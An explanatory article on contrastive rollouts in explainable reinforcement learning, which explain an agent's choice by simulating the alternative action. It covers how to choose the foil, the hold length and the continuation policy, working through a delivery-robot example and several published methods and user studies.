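# Explaining an agent's action by simulating the alternative: choosing the alternative, the time span and the level of detail

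## What a contrastive rollout is and how one is made

A contrastive rollout uses simulation to explain one decision of an artificial agent, such as a robot or a driving program. When someone asks why the agent did A rather than B, a program simulates what follows from each action and shows the person both futures together. The technique belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the part of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of agents that learned by trial and error. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and people cannot simply read the reason for a choice from the network's weights. A contrastive rollout shows the consequences of the choice without trying to interpret the network.

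### States, rewards and simulated futures

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in a *state*, which covers everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, and it takes an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer has tied to good and bad events. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state.

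Adding up the rewards over a run gives the *return*. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t for some γ a little below 1. Because chance plays a part, what matters for a decision is the expected return, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines the two usual forms of it. The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows its policy. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

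Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where a is the first action and the policy picks all the others.

A Q-value evaluates a single departure from the policy, with the agent following the policy again from the next step. If the agent can quickly repair a bad move, that move's Q-value will be only slightly below the best one.

A *rollout* is a step-by-step simulation of what happens after an action, and a *branch* is all the rollouts that start with one of the compared actions. Games and much of robotics already have hand-built simulators that can run these rollouts. Where there isn't one, the agent's developers can train a *world model*, a learned simulator. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model as a network that takes the current state and an action and predicts a probability distribution over the next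 state. Feeding each prediction back in as the new current state produces a rollout.

The term "world model" also has a wider use. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with limited computing power. The paper also warns that a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable as a simulator if it fails to track hidden state or what causes what. This warning applies directly to explanations, because viewers can't detect the problem by judging how real a rollout looks.

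### A robot at a fork

For example, a delivery robot at a fork can take a long, safe corridor or a short ramp, which it falls off at the third step one time in ten. A delivery adds 20 to its total reward, each step subtracts 1, and a fall subtracts 100 and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted.

| Route | What happens | Steps | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Delivery | 12 | 1 | 20 − 12 = 8 |
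| Ramp | Delivery | 6 | 0.9 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Ramp | Fall | 3 | 0.1 | −3 − 100 = −103 |

The expected return of the ramp is 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × (−103) = 2.3. The robot chooses the corridor, which has a higher expected return. But nine in ten ramp trips return more than the corridor does, so an explanation of this choice can easily go wrong.

The robot can wait at the fork for one step. It can also undo its first step towards the ramp, which takes one more step, but it cannot undo the second.

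The 2.3 is the value of the whole trip over the ramp, not the Q-value of the first step towards it, because a Q-value assumes that the robot returns to its policy after that step. For a robot that always maximises expected return, going back and taking the corridor is then worth −1 + 8 = 7, while carrying on over the ramp is worth only 3.3. So the robot turns round, and the Q-value of the first ramp step is −1 + 7 = 6. Waiting has a Q-value of 7 and the corridor 8.

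### Fact and foil

The idea that an explanation compares two things predates these simulation methods. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts from the observation that different people accept different explanations of the same event. A drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but the government's failure to build up food reserves might explain why India rather than some other country has a famine. The famine is the same in both cases, but people contrast it with different things.

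In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) collected this literature for AI researchers and adopted Lipton's terms *fact*, for the event that occurred, and *foil*, for the event that did not. He gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. For an agent, the fact is the action it took, or would take, at the decision in question, and the foil is the alternative action or course of action. At the fork, taking the corridor is the fact, and the foil might be taking the ramp or waiting.

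Lipton also held that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. He wrote that people would really like to compare an instance with itself, such as a sick patient with the same patient had he not fallen ill. Nobody can observe that, so people compare the patient with the closest match they can find. A simulator largely removes this obstacle, because its two branches share their entire past up to the decision and diverge at one action.

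Part of Lipton's account does not apply to rollouts, though. He looks for an earlier cause that made the difference between fact and foil, whereas a rollout runs forwards and shows consequences. Miller reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why": "how come?", which asks for a process, and "what for?", which asks for a reason. A rollout offers an answer to "what for?". *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drives down road A. If every other route would have taken longer, an observer concludes that the vehicle took road A to save time.

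That conclusion assumes that the vehicle's policy responds to travel time, which the rollout does not show. A policy could favour road A for some accidental reason left over from training and still do better in the comparison. Miller distinguishes a justification, which shows that a decision was good, from an explanation of how the system actually reached it. A contrastive rollout on its own is closer to a justification. It is evidence about the agent's reasons only to the extent that the values the agent has learned follow the consequences the viewer sees.

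### Changing the action, changing the state

Researchers use the phrase "counterfactual explanation" for two different kinds of explanation. One is the contrastive rollout, which keeps the state fixed, changes the action and shows what happens next. The other keeps the agent's policy fixed and changes the state until the agent acts differently. An example of the second kind is that the robot would have taken the ramp if the chance of a fall had been below about 5 per cent, because the ramp's expected return would then have exceeded 8.

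Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present a software library for explanations that change the state in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. They tested it on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bikes to move from one station to another. For a given decision, the library returns a different state of the system in which the agent would have chosen another transfer. Confusingly, their introduction illustrates counterfactual explanation with a contrastive rollout, in which a walking robot that turns left shows that it would have fallen into a hole had it gone straight.

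Singh and colleagues built both a forward and a reverse world model, and they argue for the reverse one. The forward model predicts what the user's preferred action would have led to, but they reason that users already know this or can work it out. The reverse model predicts the state in which the agent would have taken that action, which they argue users don't know. In an online experiment, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game-like kitchen and had to say what someone had tampered with. Those who also saw generated images of the state the agent needed understood the failures significantly better than a control group that saw the same video and snapshots without those images. No group saw forward rollouts, so the experiment supports showing the state but doesn't test whether this works better than showing the consequences. The premise that users can work out the consequences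 themselves also seems doubtful in cases like the ramp, where the outcome depends on chance and on what the robot does after its first step.

The choice between the two also depends on who is asking. A warehouse worker who wants the robot to use the ramp needs to know what to change about the ramp. Someone deciding whether to trust the robot's judgement needs to see how the trips turn out.

### COViz, step by step

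*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) gives the clearest worked-out procedure for contrastive rollouts, called COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization). Its agent drives a car on a simulated multi-lane highway and has five actions: move left, move right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. The agent has no destination. It is rewarded for how it drives (changing lanes, going fast, keeping to the right-most lane) and penalized for crashing, and a viewer is supposed to work out which of these a given agent prioritizes most.

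The procedure runs as follows.

1. The program starts a simulated drive. In each state it asks the policy for the action the agent prefers, which is the fact, and for an alternative, which is the foil.
2. It forces the agent to take the foil.
3. It lets the agent continue by its own policy and records the states it passes through, until it has k of them.
4. It reloads the saved state, carries out the preferred action, and moves on to the next state of the drive, where it starts again from step 1.
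5. When all the drives have ended, it pairs each recorded foil branch with what actually followed from the same state.

The fact branch is a stretch of the ordinary drive, so the program never simulates it separately. The viewer sees both futures in one video, where a red rectangle starts out around the agent's car and moves away from it as the two paths diverge.

In their user studies, Amitai and colleagues set k to 7, ran 200 simulated drives per agent, and used the agent's second-best action as the foil, which they assumed was the most likely alternative. The seven steps include the forced move, so in the pseudocode the foil produces the first state and the policy produces the other six. The extra computation is modest, at k simulated steps for every state visited, so a drive of 80 steps needs 560 more. The simulation finishes before any viewer takes part.

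Step 4 is essential because the second branch can start from the same point only if the environment can be put back exactly where it was. Gajcin and colleagues had to write a new function to reset their bike-sharing simulator to an arbitrary intermediate state. A physical robot has no such function, which is one reason to use a world model.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that COViz does not explicitly answer the "why" question. It lets viewers infer the agent's preferences from what the agent passed up, and in their studies viewers did this best when they also saw a chart of the agent's expected rewards.

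### Earlier and later work

COViz is an early method that adapts DISAGREEMENTS, a 2022 algorithm by two of the same researchers that shows how two agents diverge from a common state. In 2018, Jasper van der Waa and colleagues had already compared the expected consequences of an agent's behaviour with those of a user's alternative.

Several later papers loosen some of its restrictions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) keeps the question about a single action at a single moment and adds one in which the foil is an entirely different way of controlling the system, such as a simple on-off controller in place of the learned policy. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) goes beyond explaining one choice and uses alternative rollouts to judge the quality of a whole run of behaviour, which it considers good if every departure from it ends worse.

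In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) depart furthest from the other methods. They point out that COViz handles only a small set of discrete actions and picks the foil by a rule of thumb. An insulin dose can take any value, so there is no obvious "second-best" dose. Their method searches for a complete alternative sequence of actions that earns a higher return than the original while staying as close to it as possible. In their illustration, a patient's recorded hour of treatment has a return of 12.8, and a slightly different series of doses reaches 13.7. This is useful to a doctor, but a foil that must earn a higher return can only show how the agent could have done better, not why its choice was sensible.

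The literature on contrastive rollouts is still small. The version of Saulières's survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026 covers more than 250 papers and sorts the methods by what they explain. He counts 176 works that explain a policy, 90 that explain a single action, and 13 that explain a sequence of behaviour. Six of those 13 compare the agent's sequence of actions with an alternative sequence. Two of the six build the alternative from a user's question, and three compute it with a search algorithm. Most of the six compare the sequences by their rewards.

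Six is a slight undercount here, because Saulières classifies COViz as an explanation of single actions and his selection stops at 2024, so it omits the three later papers above. Even with these four added, anyone building a contrastive rollout has only about ten precedents to draw on.

### Choices the procedure leaves open

COViz fixes a value for every setting, but other values would give an equally valid contrastive rollout and sometimes a very different impression of the same decision. Whoever builds one has to settle:

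- which foil to show, since the robot at the fork could have taken the ramp or simply waited;
- for how many steps to enforce the foil (the *hold length*, which is one step in COViz), and which rule picks the actions after that (the *continuation policy*, in COViz the agent's own);
- how many steps to simulate and show, the *horizon*. After seven steps any trip over the ramp is finished and the corridor trip is not;
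- whether both branches meet the same random events, an arrangement known as *paired simulation*. The COViz pseudocode reloads the state and specifies nothing about the random numbers;
- how many rollouts each branch needs, given that a single trip over the ramp shows either a delivery or a fall and never the odds;
- whether the viewer sees the full states, as in a video, or an *outcome summary* that describes each rollout by its events, concepts, reward parts or words;
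- which of the agent's many decisions to explain in the first place, and how to find out whether the explanation helped anyone.

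## Choosing which alternative action to show

The right alternative depends first on what the viewer is asking. If the viewer asks "Why didn't you do B?", the explanation needs a rollout of B. Answering "What would have made you do B?" requires a changed state in which the agent would have chosen B, and no rollout from the actual state can supply one.

Singh and colleagues built their reverse world model to show what would have made the agent do B. The model takes B and the state that B would have led to, and predicts what came before. They trained it on the agent's own recorded experience, played backwards, so it tends to produce a situation like those in which the agent did take B. The viewer sees an image of that situation.

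In their coffee experiment, people who saw these images identified the cause of the failure 65 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent in the control group. Guessing would succeed one time in 16. For failures caused by moving an essential object, the figures were 86 and 33 per cent, but for those caused by removing an object the recipe didn't need, they were only 27 and 3 per cent. The researchers had trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any change would disrupt its behaviour. The state in which it would take B was therefore always close to that kitchen. An agent that copes with many layouts would take B in many states, and a viewer would learn less from an image of one of them.

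Some questions fit neither form because they concern a habit. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender with access to millions of songs that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. The song is a fine choice each time, so comparing it with another song doesn't explain why it is played so often. Similarly, a contrastive rollout doesn't explain why the delivery robot avoids ramps all over the building. *BXRL* proposes expressing such a habit as a number calculated from the policy, so that people can ask why the number is high, but it doesn't provide a method for answering that question.

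### Foils from the agent's own ranking

If the viewer asks "Why not B?", the builder should show B. This is the safest rule, but the viewer has to know what the agent could have done and describe it in terms the simulator accepts. "Take the ramp" describes a whole trip, but the robot's list of actions at the fork contains only a first step towards the ramp. The rule also requires a viewer to be present. COViz runs all its simulations in advance, so a program has to choose the alternative, and Amitai and colleagues leave alternatives chosen by the user to future work.

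The table applies seven rules to the fork, where the robot's actual choice, the corridor, returns 8.

| Rule for picking the foil | Foil at the fork | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the viewer | The ramp trip, if that is what the viewer asks about | 2.3 |
| Second-best Q-value | Waiting for one step, then the corridor | 7 |
| Lowest Q-value | One step towards the ramp, back again, then the corridor | 6 |
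| Random | Either of the previous two, with equal chances | 7 or 6 |
| Predicted from what people would choose | Probably the ramp trip, since it is half as long | 2.3 |
| Standard practice | The ramp trip if staff normally use the ramp; no foil if they use the corridor | 2.3 or none |
| Better than the agent's choice | None on average, although a lucky ramp trip returns 14 | none |

The second-best rule, COViz's default, gives the oddest result. It selects waiting, which nobody had asked about, because waiting scores 7 and the step towards the ramp scores 6. After either action, the robot returns to its own policy and takes the corridor, so the viewer sees the same corridor trip twice, once starting a step late.

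This will happen wherever an agent can pause or undo a move, because the alternatives that make the least difference often rank just below the best action. Amitai and colleagues had a related problem when they tried selecting states for their study by the gaps between Q-values. In the selected states, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that the two branches were almost identical. They note that this depends on the domain, since some moves can't be undone. The rule does work well for showing a close decision between two actions that lead to different places, such as two lanes of a motorway with an exit coming up.

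Using the action with the lowest Q-value as the alternative shows which action the agent rates worst. That is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a driving agent recognises a particular danger. It is poor evidence that the agent chose well, because almost any action looks sensible next to the worst one available. At the fork, this rule does pick the ramp, but the robot turns round after one step, so the viewer never sees a ramp trip unless the program also enforces the alternative for long enough.

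Nobody can have picked a random foil to make a point. Over many decisions, random foils also give a fair idea of how much the agent's choices matter. For a single decision they are usually a waste of the viewer's time, and researchers mostly use them as baselines. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) includes a weak baseline that starts at a random point and takes random actions throughout. One of the paper's proposed methods samples the deviating action from the agent's policy, so it favours alternatives that the agent might have taken. It then lets the policy continue, repeats the process from every state of the original run, and keeps the result that scores highest on a measure of quality.

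### Foils from what people expect

All these rules choose the alternative based on the agent or chance, without considering what the viewer wants to know. Miller reports that people mostly ask for explanations of events they find abnormal or unexpected. The foil, meaning the alternative they have in mind, is then the event they expected. A builder who can predict what the viewer expected can show the right foil without asking.

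In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people make this prediction about each other. Their opening example is the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered that the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

In one study, 200 people were given 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room, each with three possible alternatives. One group read a question like "Why did Sally open the window?" and said which alternative the questioner had in mind. Three other groups judged the alternatives without seeing the question. The first of these said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. The second and third knew what she did, and said which alternative was closest to it or what could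 have happened instead, respectively. Judgements of what could have happened instead best predicted which alternatives people thought the questioner had in mind, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

Learning that Sally opened the window tells people more about her, such as that she was probably hot too, and this changes which alternatives seem plausible. Someone collecting data to predict foils for a robot should therefore show people what the robot did and ask what it could have done instead. Asking them beforehand what it will do next is likely to give worse foils. However, the stories were all about people, and participants chose from three ready-made options, so nobody knows how well this applies to machines.

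A developer might also use a language model to guess the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four models, though newer models have since surpassed all four. Llama-3.1-70B's top choice of foil matched people's top choice in 12 of the 15 stories and GPT-5.2's did in 10, while those of two much smaller models matched in 6 and 5. The models' judgements of what could have happened instead did not reliably predict which foils they picked. The researchers suggest that in applications such as chatbots, people may need to state the foil outright.

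People's expectations also change as they learn about an agent. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 1 point per step and 3 points for driving through mud. A person first sees it take two extra steps to avoid some mud. The person now knows that the robot avoids mud, but not how far it will go to do so, and might expect it to take four extra steps the next time. The robot instead drives straight through, because the detour would lose 4 points and the mud loses only 3. The useful alternative to show for the second trip is the four-step detour, because this person would have predicted it.

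Forcing one action and then following the robot's policy doesn't produce that foil, because the robot steps aside and then drives through the mud after all. Lee and colleagues point out that no setting of the rewards would make a robot first avoid the mud and then cross it, so people are unlikely to have this alternative in mind. Their method keeps a model of what the person may believe about the robot's rewards. It samples several possible beliefs, works out the complete route that would be best under each, and uses these routes as foils.

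The viewer doesn't see the foils, which are used only to select the demonstrations that will surprise the viewer most. In a user study, selecting demonstrations this way made people worse at predicting the robot's behaviour in easy tests and better in difficult ones. A better model of the viewer therefore doesn't always help, and a builder whose viewers only need to predict routine behaviour may do better without one.

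If a profession has a standard practice, that practice can serve as the foil without a model of anyone's beliefs. A doctor who sees a system recommend an unusual drug will probably want to know why it didn't recommend the usual one, and earlier research found that clinicians would like explanations of this kind. *TalkToAgent* uses the same idea when it compares a learned policy with a simple on-off controller. But the standard may be out of date, a particular viewer may have had a different alternative in mind, and the method provides no foil when the agent follows the standard practice.

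### An experiment with predicted foils

The best evidence on whether the choice of alternative matters comes from a study that didn't use simulations. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of seven forms of exercise for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that this might build more muscle but would do less for her flexibility.

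To find out what many people would choose, the researchers had online workers pick exercises for other characters without AI help. They turned these picks into pairs of preferred and rejected exercises and used them to train a linear model to predict which of two exercises a layperson would prefer. The model learned how much weight people give to an exercise's intensity, its benefits, and where and with whom one does it, so it could also score exercises for new characters. The foil was the highest-scoring exercise other than the one the AI recommended.

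The analysis covered 628 participants, each of whom did five tasks alone, then 14 in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy to 71 per cent, while people without help were right about 30 per cent of the time. The learning score is the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for how well people did in the first five. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people followed.

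| Condition | Learning score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| One-sided explanation of the AI's choice | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | not applicable |

People learned significantly more with the predicted foil than with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.02), and they were about as accurate while the AI was helping them. The one-sided explanation was not significantly better than having no AI. The important comparison for choosing a foil is between predicted and random foils, and that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). It was 0.06, or about a third of one question on a five-question test.

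This may understate the value of a good foil. Buçinca and colleagues point out that their random foils were fairly reasonable, because any exercise on the list suits a character in some respect. The random foil would also have matched the model's predicted exercise one time in six. A random medical treatment would be a much worse foil. The predicted foils were imperfect too, because a single model was used for all the workers, whose choices varied a great deal. Personal models might do better, but nobody has tested them in this task.

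Having people answer first did not produce significantly more learning than the predicted foil or the one-sided explanation, even though the AI compared its recommendation with the person's actual choice, which should have been the ideal foil. When a person's answer matched the AI's, there was nothing to contrast, so the person got a one-sided explanation, which may have weakened the effect. People who answered first also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted foil, presumably because the AI kept telling them why they were wrong. A builder who lets viewers name the foil should probably let them do so by asking a question, without making them commit to an answer first.

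None of the contrastive explanations made people significantly less likely to follow bad advice. When the AI's advice was wrong, people got 14 per cent of answers right, against 29 per cent on the same tasks without help. The researchers attribute this to the foil always being worse than the recommendation. When the simulated AI was meant to be wrong, it recommended the layperson's favourite wrong answer and used their second favourite as the foil, so participants compared two wrong answers and chose the better one.

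The explanations in this study were very different from contrastive rollouts. Participants read reasons written by a language model for one-off choices, with no sequence of events to follow, and the study measured whether they got better at the task themselves, not whether they understood the AI. It supports predicting the foil when the aim is to teach, but gives no direct evidence that a predicted foil helps people understand or judge an agent whose simulated futures they watch.

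### When nobody has named the foil

A program can also cover every foil that the viewer could reasonably mean, instead of guessing which one they have in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) works out how to do this for belief-desire-intention agents. The designers of these programs write down goals and possible plans for reaching them, and the programs choose among the plans based on their current beliefs. The goals and plans form a tree. In Winikoff's example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee can get it from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. To use the kitchen, it needs a staff card, either its own or somebody else's.

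A valid foil is an action that the agent could have taken instead of the fact. Checking this directly would mean exploring all the possible runs, so Winikoff uses a test on the tree. The fact and the foil must lie on different options under the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. If the agent fetched its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to the office and going to the shop. Paying at the shop is not valid, because the agent would have to go there first.

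When a question includes a foil, the program gives only the reasons that bear on the contrast. The full explanation of why the agent fetched its own card has six parts, including that it wanted kitchen coffee, that the colleague wasn't in her office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card, only two parts remain, that it had its own card and that it prefers using its own.

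When a question doesn't state a foil, the program generates an explanation for each valid foil and takes the union. It leaves out a reason only if that reason is irrelevant to every foil. The result always includes the reason the person wanted, but it can be long. In the coffee example, the explanation for the foil of going to the shop already includes all six parts, so the union is no shorter than the full explanation.

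Winikoff also tested explanations on people, using scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants preferred contrastive explanations to full ones in two of the six scenarios, preferred full ones in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The foil was flipping it by throwing it, so the program left out of the contrastive explanation that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suggests that people hadn't been thinking of throwing the pancake. They may have wondered why the robot flipped it at all, in which case they needed the reason that the program had left out.

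Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, find unstated foils in a different structure, a record of which arguments attack one another. Their systems reach conclusions by weighing these arguments, as in an application that helps the Dutch police identify fraudulent online shops. The system can look up what competes with the accepted conclusion and use that as the foil.

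Both methods need someone to have written down which options are alternatives to each other. An agent whose policy is a neural network has a list of actions but no such record. The closest equivalent for rollouts is to group actions by where they lead and use one foil from each group. At the fork, one group contains the actions after which the robot still takes the corridor, and the other contains the ramp trip. A union includes a reason shared by several foils only once, whereas each additional foil in a set of rollouts adds another whole video to watch.

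### Foils that would have done better

The remaining rule looks for an alternative that beats what the agent did. Dong and colleagues measure how far an alternative series of insulin doses departs from the original by taking the difference at each step as a fraction of the original dose and adding up these fractions. They then train a new policy to earn a high return with a small departure, by maximising

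G(τ′) − λD(τ, τ′),

where τ is the original run, τ′ the alternative, G the return, D the departure and λ the weight given to staying close. A doctor can also fix some doses in advance, such as 0.03 units whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL, and the search then changes only the others.

This rule is good at finding faults, so it is useful to a developer who wants to improve the agent. According to Dong's AIhub summary, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), the method found a better alternative in more than 50 to 80 per cent of test cases, leaving nothing to show in the others. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) applies the same idea to separate actions instead of doses. It looks for the best outcome the agent could have reached by changing at most k of its actions, and compares this with changing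 them at random or greedily, one step at a time.

An alternative may do better than the original run only by luck. Dong and colleagues count an alternative as better if its return is higher than that of the original run, and they count a case as a success if at least one of a fixed number of generated alternatives is better. By that standard, any ramp trip without a fall beats the corridor, with a return of 14 against 8. A viewer who saw only that trip would conclude that the robot had made a mistake, although the ramp is the worse choice on average. The policy they train maximises the average return, so it would not learn to take this ramp, but the builder still has to make sure that the single run on the screen represents that average.

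### Weak foils, and when to show several

An agent looks good when its action is compared with a bad enough alternative. The second-best rule can cause this weak-foil problem even when no one intends to mislead.

Suppose the warehouse repairs the ramp, so the robot would now fall only one time in 50. The expected return of the ramp trip rises to 0.98 × 14 + 0.02 × (−103) = 11.7, and the corridor is now the wrong choice. But the robot learned its values before the repair and still takes the corridor. It still ranks waiting second, and an accurate simulation still gives a return of 7 for waiting and 8 for the corridor. As before, the viewer sees the robot beat its closest alternative, and can't tell that it ignored a much better one. Showing the action with the lowest Q-value doesn't help, because in that simulation the robot steps towards the ramp, turns round because its values are outdated,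 and gets a return of 6.

If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, then choosing and scoring the alternative by the agent's own Q-values can only confirm its choice, because no alternative can score higher. Simulated returns can expose a mistake if the simulator is more accurate than the Q-values and the alternative comes from another source, such as the viewer, standard practice or a search for better actions.

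An explainer may also choose a weak foil deliberately. Miller notes that the explainer may want to win trust while the recipient wants to understand, and that a less accurate explanation may then be more persuasive. A company that wants regulators to approve its vehicle has a reason to compare each manoeuvre with a crash. The wrong recommendations in the exercise study suggest that this tactic could work. Requiring companies to state how they pick the foil, and to fix that rule before seeing the rollouts, would help. Searching for better alternatives as well would help more, since even a search that finds none gives the viewer information that a win over a single chosen foil does not.

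If the viewer has named a foil, one is normally enough. Showing several makes sense when the question is open, or when different foils would lead the viewer to different conclusions about the agent, as at the original fork, before the repair. Compared with waiting, the robot seems to be in a hurry, because it saves a step without giving anything up, but compared with the ramp trip it seems cautious, because it takes six extra steps to avoid a fall. A viewer who saw both foils could work out that the robot cares about time but cares more about avoiding a fall. A third foil, the step towards the ramp and back, would add nothing, since like waiting it only makes the robot late. If there is room for just one foil, it should be the ramp trip, because people are likely to ask about it and it is the one that could show the robot to be wrong.

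## Deciding how long the alternative is enforced and who acts afterwards

Choosing the ramp as the foil doesn't guarantee that the viewer will see a ramp trip. The builder also has to set how long the program enforces the foil (the hold length) and which policy takes over afterwards (the continuation policy). There are four main designs, each used to answer a different question.

| Design | Question it answers | What the robot does at the fork | Expected return |
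|---|---|---|---|
| Force one action, then return control to the agent | What would this agent do after one different move? | Steps towards the ramp, turns round, takes the corridor | 6 |
| Hold the action for an interval | What if the agent kept doing this for a while? | Crosses the ramp, if the hold lasts at least two steps | 2.3 |
| Follow a whole alternative policy | What if a different rule were in charge? | Crosses the ramp, if the rule is "take the shortest route" | 2.3 |
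| Impose the foil as a constraint and re-plan | What is the best possible result if this has to happen? | Turns round if it only has to start towards the ramp; crosses if it has to use the ramp | 6 or 2.3 |

The corridor's return of 8 is higher than the foil's in every row. But a viewer who sees a return of 6 for the foil will conclude that trying the ramp would have lost the robot very little, when the ramp trip would actually have lost it 5.7.

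### When the agent undoes the foil

COViz forces one action and then lets the agent continue by its own policy. This is the right design for finding out whether a single mistake matters, because it shows whether the agent can recover. It is poorly suited to answering "Why don't you take the ramp?", because the person is asking about a whole trip.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. COViz constrains only one action, and where actions are small and frequent, the agent can often reverse the deviation or carry on with little effect on the outcome. This is also why they got nearly identical branches when they selected states by the gaps between Q-values. A large gap, meant to mark an important decision, also gives the agent a strong reason to undo the foil. The robot turns round after one step towards the ramp for the same reason.

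A hold of two steps solves the problem at the fork, because the robot can't undo the second step and forcing a third would change nothing. The builder can find this point by lengthening the hold one step at a time until the foil's outcome stops changing. Here the expected return is 6 for one step and 2.3 for two or more. After the warehouse has repaired the ramp, the longer hold also exposes the robot's mistake. With one forced step, the robot still turns round and gets 6, but with two it crosses the ramp and gets 11.7, which is more than the corridor's 8. Some environments have no such point, such as an empty motorway, where a car can always change back to its old lane.

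The problem gets worse the more often an agent acts. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves this for agents whose environment changes smoothly. Suppose the agent makes a decision every δt seconds. During that time an action earns a reward proportional to δt and moves the state by an amount proportional to δt, so the value of the next state differs from the value of the present one by a similarly small amount. The result is

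Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt),

where O(δt) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. An agent that decides ten times as often gives each single action about a tenth of the effect. At 100 decisions a second, a one-step foil lasts a hundredth of a second, and the viewer will see two identical videos.

*q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) defines a Q-value for an action that the agent holds for a fixed interval before it returns to its policy. The length of the interval doesn't depend on how often the agent makes decisions. Builders of contrastive rollouts should likewise set the hold length in seconds, because otherwise the explanation will change whenever an engineer speeds up the controller.

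Holding one action constant is also limiting, since few sensible alternatives consist of one action. To change lanes, for example, a driver steers left and then straightens up. Steering left for three seconds would take the car off the road. In such cases the foil has to be a sequence. Saulières describes a design that carries out the user's proposed sequence of actions before returning to the agent's policy. This works if the user can list the actions in advance, but if the right action depends on what happens along the way, the foil has to be a policy.

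### Building an alternative policy from a question

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) gives the earliest detailed method for turning a question into a policy. In its example, an agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it moves up and then right instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up. Forcing a single action cannot reproduce this alternative, because the switch from right to up depends on where the wall is.

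The method leaves the agent's learned Q-values, Q_t, as they are and adds a second set, Q_I, that favours the actions in the user's question:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

The agent then chooses its actions from Q_f in its usual way, and the result is the foil policy. Q_I is zero for actions that the user didn't mention. For the user's action a_f to beat the agent's own choice a_t, the bonus therefore has to be larger than the loss the agent expects from switching:

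Q_I(s, a_f) > Q_t(s, a_t) − Q_t(s, a_f).

At the fork, the bonus for the ramp has to exceed 8 − 6 = 2. One step later, where going back is worth 7 and carrying on 3.3, the bonus has to exceed 3.7.

The program learns Q_I in simulation, starting from the state s_t in which the agent made its decision. In each later state s_i it gives the user's action the reward

R_I(s_i, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(s_i, s_t) · [R(s_i, a_f) − R(s_i, a_t)] · (1 + ε).

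Here R is the ordinary reward, λ is the agent's discount factor and λ_f is the one used for Q_I. The number ε is positive and sets how strongly the program favours the user's action. The weight w makes the bonus fade with the distance d from the original decision:

w(s_i, s_t) = exp(−(d(s_i, s_t) / σ)²).

The weight is 1 at the decision itself, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. The rule is to run the simulation for n ≥ 3σ steps because by then the bonus has practically vanished and the foil policy has turned back into the agent's own.

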